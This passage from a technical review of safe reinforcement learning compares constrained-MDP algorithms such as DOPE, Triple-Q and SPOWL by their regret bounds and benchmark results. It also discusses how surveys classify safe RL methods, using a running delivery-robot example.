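The strictest requirement is that no episode's policy exceeds the budget. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) concludes, much as García and Fernández do, that an agent can't meet this requirement in an unknown CMDP without further assumptions. A bound on hard violation still limits how often the agent is far over budget. If hard violation over K episodes is at most √K, then at most √K/0.01 of those episodes can exceed the budget by 0.01 or more. That is up to 10% of the episodes when K is 1 million, and up to 1% when K is 100 million.

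### DOPE: a model and a known safe policy

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, make the further assumption that the agent starts with a safe baseline policy and knows its expected cost, which is below the budget. Their model-based algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the baseline policy for a set number of episodes and count the transitions.
2. Work out which models are plausible given the counts.
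3. Raise the estimated cost of every action in proportion to the uncertainty about it, and raise its estimated reward too.
4. Find the plausible model and the policy that together give the highest raised return while keeping the raised cost within the budget. Run that policy for one episode, update the counts and return to step 2.

The raised costs keep the agent safe, and the raised rewards stop it from following the baseline forever. In a simplified version of the delivery robot example, the baseline always takes the long route. The robot starts with no data about the wet tile, so it assumes that every crossing ends in a fall, and the budget of 0.05 lets it cross on 5% of deliveries. After about 760 deliveries, it has crossed 38 times and fallen about four times. Adding two standard errors to an estimated fall rate of 0.1 gives 0.197, which permits the short route on 25% of deliveries.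 After about 1,380 more deliveries, it has crossed 384 times and may take the short route 38% of the time. Its loss per delivery has dropped from 0.45 to 0.12, and it has never exceeded its average budget, although it has fallen about 38 times.

Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs is within the budget in expectation, and that

Regret ≤ Õ(S H³ √(AK) / m)

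where m is the margin between the budget and the baseline's cost. The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Yu and colleagues later reduced H³ to H^2.5 with a tighter penalty for uncertainty. They also found a minor flaw in DOPE's penalty, which could increase with more data although the proof needs it never to do so, and they supplied a fix.

A baseline that already uses most of the budget leaves little for untried actions, so m appears in the denominator. Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret for algorithms that guarantee zero violation when an adversary may choose the losses. The bound includes a term that grows with √K and another that is inversely proportional to the baseline's margin.

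### Triple-Q: two tables and a running total

Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Triple-Q, a value-learning algorithm. It keeps one table of action values for reward, another for safety, and a running total Z of how far the agent has exceeded its limit. Written in terms of cost, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

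Q(s, a) − (Z/η) Q_cost(s, a)

where η is a constant that depends on K. The ratio Z/η acts as the Lagrange multiplier. Z changes only once every K^0.6 episodes, because the tables need time to adjust to each new multiplier. In a run of a million episodes, it changes about 250 times.

Triple-Q doesn't need to be given a baseline policy. It assumes only that some policy meets the budget with some margin. But it explores by giving untried actions a bonus in both tables, so they look both rewarding and safe, whereas DOPE treats them as dangerous. Triple-Q's early episodes can therefore be well over budget.

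The algorithm makes up for them later by aiming for a cost slightly below the budget. This margin is proportional to K^−0.2, and over K episodes it adds up to a loss proportional to K^0.8, the same growth rate as the proven regret.

| | DOPE | Triple-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Model-based | Value learning |
| Regret bound | S H³ √(AK) / m | H⁴ √(SA) K^(4/5) / m |
| Violation | None in any episode, with high probability | None in the sum over all episodes, if K is large enough |
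| Assumption | Known safe baseline policy, with margin m | Some policy exists with margin m |

According to these bounds, DOPE needs 100 times as many episodes to reduce its average loss per episode to a tenth, while Triple-Q needs 100,000 times as many. Triple-Q's advantage is that it uses less memory. A model needs an entry for every possible next state, so with 1,000 states it takes up about 1,000 times as much space as a Q-table.

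Both bounds require an impractical number of episodes. Suppose the delivery robot's problem has three states, two actions and two steps per episode, with a margin of 0.05. Without constants and logarithms, DOPE's formula gives about 115,000 deliveries with the baseline policy before any exploration. Triple-Q's guarantee of zero violation starts at about 10¹⁹ deliveries, even without the logarithms.

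### Does the gap have to exist?

In 2021, nobody had proved that value learning must have higher regret, and Wei and colleagues called the best possible rate for model-free algorithms an open question. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2023) later presented PRI, a model-free algorithm whose regret grows only as H√K, ignoring logarithmic factors.

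PRI relies on an old result that a CMDP with N constraints has an optimal policy that makes at most N random decisions. The delivery robot has one budget, so it needs to randomise only its choice of route. PRI first runs Triple-Q repeatedly, with and without certain actions, and discards an action if the agent earns about as much without it. It then learns how often to use each of the few deterministic policies that remain, and combines them into one random policy. For the delivery robot, the remaining policies would be "always short" and "always long", each with a weight of one half. PRI's safety margin shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so the total loss from the margin is much smaller than Triple-Q's.

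The proof applies only to CMDPs that are "well-separated", a condition Zhou and colleagues define. They also prove that any learning algorithm, with or without a model, has regret or violation of at least order H√K on some well-separated problem, so no model-based method could improve on √K for all such problems.

The gap also does not depend on letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) presents a model-free algorithm for hard violation, a measure that does not allow such offsetting. Yu and colleagues report that the algorithm's regret and hard violation both grow as √K. *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* introduces APMPO, which builds no full model and comes close to the best possible result, also without offsetting. The gap between DOPE and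 Triple-Q therefore reflects the algorithms and proofs available in 2021, not a limit on value learning.

The algorithms that Yu and colleagues list as safe in every episode are all model-based. A model helps because the agent can calculate the worst plausible cost of a policy before running it. But Mestres and colleagues' policy search algorithm, when started from a safe policy, also keeps each new policy within the limit with high probability. A known safe start seems to matter more here than the class of learner. Tables of results can make it hard to tell which algorithms are safe in every episode. Zhou and colleagues' table, for example, gives a violation of 0 both for Triple-Q, which may break the limit early on, and for model-based algorithms that never break it.

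A good regret bound doesn't ensure good performance. OptPess-LP, an earlier model-based algorithm, has a regret bound that grows as √K, like DOPE's, and the same safety guarantee. When Bura and colleagues ran both on two small problems, averaging 20 runs, OptPess-LP used its baseline policy for so long that its regret kept growing linearly, while DOPE soon began to improve. They compared DOPE only with other model-based algorithms, not with value learning.

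### SPOWL and five other methods

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) compared model-based methods with policy search on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They developed one of the methods, SPOWL.

SPOWL combines a planner with a policy. At each step, it simulates three-step plans and uses critics to estimate what follows. A plan qualifies only if its predicted return is at least the average for the policy's own plans and its predicted cost is no higher than their average. SPOWL then executes the plan's first action if the critics rate it at least as good as the policy's action on both reward and cost. Otherwise, it executes the policy's action.

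The moving threshold replaces a fixed per-plan cost limit, which Latyshev and colleagues found hard to set. If the planner counts only the predicted costs of the next three steps, a limit of 1 still allows about 70 violations in 200 steps. If it also includes the cost critic's long-term estimate, a low limit blocks exploration early in training, when the policy is still unsafe and its estimated cost is high.

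The other methods were SafeDreamer; TD-MPC2, a world-model method that ignores safety; and three that are model-free in the broad sense, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CVPO. CVPO is a policy search method that can reuse old data. All the methods trained for 5 million steps on distance readings and the agent's joint positions instead of camera images. In the table, the number after a method's name is its cost limit per episode, and each cell gives the final reward, then the final cost.

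| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lag (2) | PPO-Lag (25) | CPO (25) | CVPO (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 19.2 / 31.0 | 15.3 / 22.9 |
| Point, harder goals | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 3.2 / 26.1 | 2.0 / 22.6 |
| Point, pushing | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 1.5 / 33.5 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 2.4 / 25.5 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
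| Point, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 1.3 / 22.8 | 10.1 / 53.6 |
| Car, goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 21.6 / 25.6 | 20.2 / 34.8 |
| Doggo, goals | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Ant, goals | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 0 / 0 | 4.3 / 41.5 |

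SPOWL earned the highest reward of the safe methods on every task except the button task, where CVPO matched it with ten times the cost. SafeDreamer earned much less reward than SPOWL on all seven tasks. Its cost was near zero on five of them but reached 10.3 on the easiest.

The fairest pairing in the table for comparing classes is SafeDreamer and PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2, because both aim for very little harm. SafeDreamer earned more reward on five of the seven tasks. Its cost was lower on five tasks, and both methods had zero cost on the other two. SafeDreamer also earned more reward than every method with a limit of 25 on the harder goals and the pushing task, but one of those methods, CPO, earned over three times as much as SafeDreamer with the car.

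Latyshev and colleagues write that the model-free methods learned the tasks with the four-legged robots Ant and Doggo, where SafeDreamer stagnated. Their figures don't support this for Doggo, where all four model-free methods have a reward of 0 and SafeDreamer has 1.1. With Ant, PPO-Lagrangian and CVPO learned something, but their rewards were only 5.1 and 4.3, compared with 38.9 for SPOWL. SafeDreamer's failure with Ant had a technical cause, since it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the task can end sooner. Methods with world models can handle both robots, as SPOWL and TD-MPC2 do.

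#### Harm during training

The comparison also measured the cost rate during training, given here per 1,000 steps, the length of a full episode.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lag (2) | PPO-Lag (25) | CPO (25) | CVPO (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 13.3 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 36.1 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Point, harder goals | 28.0 | 22.1 | 39.7 | 57.0 | 35.4 | 39.1 |
| Point, pushing | 10.3 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 25.3 |
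| Point, buttons | 26.9 | 15.9 | 39.5 | 39.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| Car, goals | 11.3 | 12.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 28.3 |
| Doggo, goals | 28.6 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| Ant, goals | 27.5 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 63.8 | 46.6 | 59.8 |

SPOWL looks much less safe by this measure. On the first task, its final policy has a cost of 1.5 per episode, which would come to 7,500 over 5,000 episodes, but its actual total during training was about 66,500. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may violate the constraints early in training. SafeDreamer did less harm than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks. The three methods with a limit of 25 exceeded it on average in 20 of their 21 results. The exception was CPO on Doggo, where it earned no reward.

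#### Planning and acting with the same model

Latyshev and colleagues also tested SPOWL's planner and its policy separately. Planning worked well for the point robot, whose movements are easy to predict, and it reduced harm during training on the pushing task. The policy learned faster with Doggo, and the planner caught up only near the end. This test is better controlled than the main comparison because both versions had the same type of model and critics. But it compares two ways of using a model, since the policy also learned from the model's internal states.

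### CAPSULE: adding a model to policy search

In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested what a policy search method gains when a learned model is used to correct its actions. They trained several neural networks on a million recorded transitions to predict the next state. A control barrier filter then used these predictions, with a margin for uncertainty, to adjust each action of a policy trained with TRPO. If no action satisfied the barrier condition, the filter allowed a small violation with a heavy penalty.

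Narava and colleagues compared CAPSULE with TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on three simulated walking and running robots with speed limits. Each method trained for a million steps with five random seeds. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on all three robots, and its returns were comparable to those of the other methods. TRPO-Lagrangian earned higher returns on two of the robots but exceeded the speed limit far more often.

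The results show how safety changed as training progressed, but not the total harm done in training, because Narava and colleagues counted violations in ten separate evaluation episodes after each policy update. CAPSULE also started with as many recorded transitions as it later collected, and the comparison leaves out any harm done in recording them.

Narava and colleagues gave the other methods a cost limit of 0 for fairness. But with that limit, a standard Lagrange multiplier can only rise, because the cost is never below 0. Latyshev and colleagues' results suggest that lowering the limit is also a poor way to make such methods safer. With a limit of 2 instead of 25, PPO-Lagrangian earned less reward on most tasks, and its final cost was higher on three tasks.

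### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should report harm both during and after training, because the ranking can depend on how long the robot will be in use. On the pushing task, SafeDreamer's total training cost was about 35,500 and SPOWL's about 51,500. If both robots then kept their final policies, SafeDreamer would add a cost of 7.3 per episode and SPOWL 1.8, so SPOWL's total would be lower after about 2,900 more episodes.

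Harm also has to be reported alongside reward, because a robot that cannot move can still score as safe. Latyshev and colleagues attribute the planner's low early cost with Doggo to its inability to move the robot in any direction. CPO's zeros on the two four-legged robots have a similar meaning.

In a direct comparison, the learners should start with equivalent knowledge, and any data collected beforehand should count towards their data totals. Wendl and colleagues came close to this by giving SOOPER and its competitors the same prior policy. DOPE and Triple-Q don't start with equivalent knowledge, because only DOPE has a safe policy to fall back on.

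Comparisons at equal numbers of steps are harder to judge. Five million steps favour methods that learn quickly from little data, as world models are meant to do. Model-free methods had up to 100 million steps in the tests of LAMBDA and 500 million in *CRAX*, though *CRAX* leaves out model-based methods. A score of 0 for Doggo after 5 million steps may therefore be weak evidence of what policy search can eventually achieve. On real hardware, however, the smaller number of steps is more realistic. Reporting results at several points in training would show both how well methods learn from little data and what they eventually achieve. Reporting computing time would also help, since SPOWL's planning requires more computation than a plain policy.

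A test with few training runs can miss serious failures. If one run in five ends with a dangerous policy, a test with five seeds will miss this about a third of the time. Latyshev and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used, and the spread is sometimes nearly as large as the result, as with SafeDreamer's cost of 10.3 ± 9.5 on the first task. It would also help if people with no stake in any of the methods ran the tests and spent equal effort tuning each one. SPOWL and CAPSULE each did best overall in tests run by their own developers.

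These experiments cover only part of the taxonomy. Their model-free methods are all policy search, so the evidence on value learning comes mainly from proofs about small tabular problems. None of the experiments includes a relational learner. Safety-Gymnasium supplies distance readings and joint angles, so testing relational learners there would first require building detectors for hazards, boxes and goals. For a fair comparison, the other learners would need the same detectors.

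## Where the four classes overlap and how later surveys divide the field

The regret proofs compare model-based methods with value learning, and the robot experiments compare them with policy search, but in both cases researchers call the other side "model-free". The confusion starts with the four classes, which answer three different questions:

- Does the agent learn a model of the environment?
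- Does it optimise values or the parameters of a policy?
- Does it describe a state by numbers, or by objects and the relations between them?

The answer to one question about an algorithm doesn't determine the answers to the others, so there are eight possible combinations, more than four labels can cover.

### Methods that fit two classes

The table by García and Fernández already contains such a case. It lists the method from *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Di Castro, Tamar and Mannor, 2012) as model-free. The method, which limits the variance of the return, learns no model, so the label is correct in the broad sense. But the method also changes a policy directly, which is how the survey defines policy search.

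The label matters when choosing a learner. If the delivery robot takes the short route half the time, its return has a variance of 4.75. A policy search robot can estimate this variance from the returns of its deliveries, but a value learner can't get it from its table. If the short route always gave a return of exactly 9, the values in the table would be the same but the variance would be only 0.25. To enforce a limit on variance, the value learner would need another table, for example of squared returns.

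Moving this row to policy search would also weaken the survey's verdict on that class, which considered only evolutionary methods.

Actor-critic methods are a much larger group that falls into two classes. They train a policy (the actor) using values that a critic estimates, as PPO-Lagrangian usually does. The boundary between plain policy search and actor-critic learning is unclear. For example, when the delivery robot subtracts its average return of 8.5 from every return to reduce noise, it is already using an estimate of the value of its starting state.

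Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, divides algorithms by the functions they estimate during learning. An algorithm is model-based if it estimates transitions and rewards, model-free if it estimates action values but no model, and policy-based if it estimates only a policy. R-max is therefore model-based, although it also computes action values. Abel calls the boundaries "relatively loose"; applied strictly, they would put a policy gradient method with a critic in a different class from the same method without one.

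The choice of boundary can also affect research results. Abel cites work by Sun and colleagues that found a difference in efficiency between model-based and model-free methods under one way of dividing them, but that result may not hold under another.

Methods that train a policy inside a learned model are both model-based and policy search. One example is LAMBDA, whose paper is titled *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues first separates model-based from model-free algorithms, then divides only the model-free ones into value-based methods and policy optimisation, so methods like LAMBDA do not fit neatly into its scheme. The textbook does say that a learned model can speed up a model-free learner, which is close to what LAMBDA does.

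A relational learner can also belong to any of the other classes. Driessens and Džeroski's agent chose actions by their predicted values, so it was a value learner that described states in terms of objects. The table-setting robot of Martínez, Alenyà and Torras learned rules about the effects of actions and used those rules to plan, so it was model-based.

### Nine algorithms on three questions

The following table places nine algorithms on the three questions and gives the classes from 2015 that fit each one.

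| Algorithm | Learns a model? | What it optimises | Description of states | Classes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | No | Values | Numbers | Value learning |
| Koppejan and Whiteson | No | Policy parameters | Numbers | Policy search |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | Policy parameters, with critics | Numbers | Policy search, partly value learning |
| DOPE | Yes | A policy planned from the model | Table entries | Model-based |
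| LAMBDA | Yes | Policy parameters, with critics | Compressed images | Model-based, policy search |
| SafeDreamer, planning version | Yes | Short sequences of actions | Compressed images | Model-based |
| Driessens and Džeroski | No | Values | Objects and relations | Relational, value learning |
| Martínez and colleagues | Yes | Plans | Objects and relations | Relational, model-based |
| Probabilistic logic shield | No, the designer supplies the rules | Policy parameters | Images for the policy, objects and relations for the shield | Policy search, relational |

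Five of the nine systems need two labels. The three questions also have weaknesses, because DOPE, SafeDreamer's planner and the table-setting robot optimise a plan rather than a table of values or a network's parameters. A system with a logic shield can also represent the same state in two ways, each for a different purpose.

### In defence of the learner column

García and Fernández used the four classes for one column of a descriptive table and did not propose dividing the whole field by them. The column's heading, "Allowed Learner", suggests that it is for looking up which kind of learner can be used with a given safety method.

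It works fairly well for that purpose. Three methods in the table measure risk by the temporal-difference error, and all three are value learners, which compute that error anyway. The four that depend on ergodicity, an accurate model or how unpredictable an action's outcomes are are all model-based, because these measures require knowing where actions lead. The five that get their safety from initial knowledge include two value learners, two policy search methods and the relational learner, because demonstrations or a competent starting policy can help an agent whatever it estimates.

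So the column tracks which risk measures a learner can use, but mainly because it reflects whether the agent has a model. Even so, a value learner could use ergodicity if its designer supplied the model. The table gives no similar reason for a separate relational class, since its only relational method is one of the five that rely on initial knowledge.

### Model-based against model-free

Gu and colleagues kept the distinction between model-based and model-free methods and made it the main division of their review. They also distinguish policy-based from value-based methods, but as a secondary division. Grouping methods by whether they use a model highlights the trade-off between learning efficiently from data and having to build an accurate model.

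The division is useful only if methods are placed correctly. An early version of the review by Gu and colleagues has a table of ten model-based methods, but only one entry mentions a learned model. That entry is a policy gradient method by Polymenakos and colleagues, which predicts trajectories with a Gaussian process. Most of the others are actor-critic methods or methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier alongside a policy. They include the conservative safety critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, which predict failure without predicting the next state. A paper by Miryoosefi and Jin appears in both the model-based and model-free tables.

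These placements could mislead readers about whether learning a model makes convergence easier to prove. The tables list a convergence analysis for seven of the ten model-based entries and four of the ten model-free entries. But all seven are actor-critic or multiplier methods whose descriptions mention no learned model, and the method with the Gaussian process has no convergence analysis.

### Strength of guarantee

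Brunke and colleagues (2022) survey robot learning methods by how firmly they enforce safety. Gu and colleagues describe the survey as taking a control theory perspective and distinguishing soft, probabilistic and hard constraints.

For the delivery robot, a soft constraint might be a penalty for each fall. If the penalty is less than 10, the robot always takes the short route and earns 9 per delivery before penalties. A probabilistic constraint might allow a fall on at most 5% of deliveries, so the robot can earn 8.5. A hard constraint allows no falls, so the robot takes the long route and earns 8. Unlike sorting by learner, sorting by constraint shows how much less the robot earns under a stricter requirement.

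But a probability can refer to different things. The high probability in DOPE's guarantee refers to whether the agent was misled by its data, not to how likely a particular delivery is to end in a fall. Guarantees of the same strength can also require different knowledge from the designer. A hard constraint may rest on an exact model or simply on a route with no wet tiles.

### Form of intervention

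Krasowski and colleagues sort safeguards by whether they mask, replace or project an unsafe action. Unlike the other surveys' main divisions, this scheme brings out the practical problem of fitting the safeguard to the learner, such as deciding which action gets the credit after an override.

The scheme applies to any learner, but it leaves out methods that have no separate safeguard, such as PPO-Lagrangian, which makes the policy itself safer and never overrides an action. The three forms also don't distinguish safeguards by how they determine what is safe. SOOPER and the failsafe controllers that Krasowski and colleagues discuss both use replacement, but SOOPER checks safety with a model it is still learning, whereas provably safe methods need a reliable model from the start.

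### Form of constraint

Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by which of seven mathematical forms the safety limit takes. The table applies each form to the delivery robot, with a cost of 1 for a fall and a limit of 0.05, and shows the largest share of deliveries on which the robot may take the short route. In the last column, the short route has two wet tiles, and the robot gets up after a fall and continues.

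| What must stay within the limit | One wet tile | Two wet tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 50% | 25% |
| Average number of visits to unsafe states | 50% | 25% |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | 50% | 26% |
| Average cost of each step, with a limit that may vary over time | 50% | 50% |
| Total cost of every episode | 0% | 0% |
| Cost of every step, with a fixed limit | 0% | 0% |
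| Cost of every step, with a limit that may vary over time | 0% | 0% |

The seven forms give only two different answers when there is one wet tile. With a second wet tile, it matters whether the limit applies to the whole delivery or to each step. A limit of 0.05 on the average cost per step allows twice as many short routes as the same limit on the total cost.

Wachi and colleagues prove that two of the forms of constraint are general enough to cover the other common ones, either exactly or by a stricter substitute. For example, a limit on the total cost of every episode can become a limit on each step equal to the remaining budget. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6, the next step may cost at most 4. A stricter substitute keeps the agent safe but may lower its return.

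This scheme groups together algorithms that a division by class of learner would separate. CPO, LAMBDA and DOPE all have a limit on average total cost, although CPO learns no model, LAMBDA trains a policy inside a learned model, and DOPE plans with one. Wachi and colleagues' table lists a safety guarantee for DOPE, both during training and after convergence, and none for CPO or LAMBDA. The form of the limit therefore doesn't determine whether an algorithm can guarantee it.

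The scheme can also separate algorithms that work in similar ways. Recovery RL and conservative safety critics both use a critic to estimate the risk of failure, but the scheme lists Recovery RL under visits to unsafe states and conservative safety critics under average total cost. These two formulations are identical if the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so the separation reflects how the developers formulated the problem more than what their algorithms do.

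Wachi and colleagues acknowledge they leave out limits on variance, requirements that the agent be able to return, and rules in temporal logic. The seven forms therefore do not cover Di Castro and colleagues' method, Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, or Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank.

### Where the data come from

Methods in all four classes can also differ in whether the agent collects its own data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2023), a survey in Chinese, divides the field into three classes. Two of them, changing the learning process and changing the learning objective, resemble García and Fernández's main division. The third is offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded data.

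Wachi and colleagues also separate online from offline algorithms, and note that offline ones are inherently safe during training because they don't interact with the environment. This is true of value learners, policy search methods and model-based learners, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will be safe when it acts.

### Policy search and relational learning in recent surveys

None of three surveys from 2025 and 2026 appears to use the four classes, judging by how they describe their schemes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) concentrates on the constrained criterion and on safety for teams of agents. It groups policy gradient methods with safety guarantees together, so it keeps part of policy search as a way to solve constrained problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraints* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sorts constraints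 into three forms, including soft and hard ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) covers agents that keep learning while their environment changes. It sorts algorithms by safety mechanism and constraints by formulation.

DI-engine's *Safe RL*, a guide for users of a reinforcement learning library, has a simpler arrangement. It classifies every algorithm by whether it solves the constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier and, separately, by whether it is model-based. PPO-Lagrangian has a multiplier but no model, LAMBDA has both, and CRPO has neither. Using two separate criteria avoids the difficulty that Gammelli and colleagues' textbook has with LAMBDA.

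Relational learning is not a main class in any of these schemes, although a survey could cover it under another heading. The closest heading in the older surveys is formal methods, which check or enforce rules written in logic. Gu and colleagues discuss several such methods, including one by Anderson and colleagues that combines neural networks with symbolic policies that a program can verify. They warn that formal methods usually depend heavily on knowledge of the model and require a great deal of computation in large or continuous problems.

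But a logical rule need not be relational. A relational rule can apply to new objects unchanged. The water tank shield's rule refers to one valve and one water level, so the designer would have to write it again for a second tank. Neither the 2015 survey's main taxonomy nor the later schemes sort algorithms by whether their rules can apply to new objects in this way.
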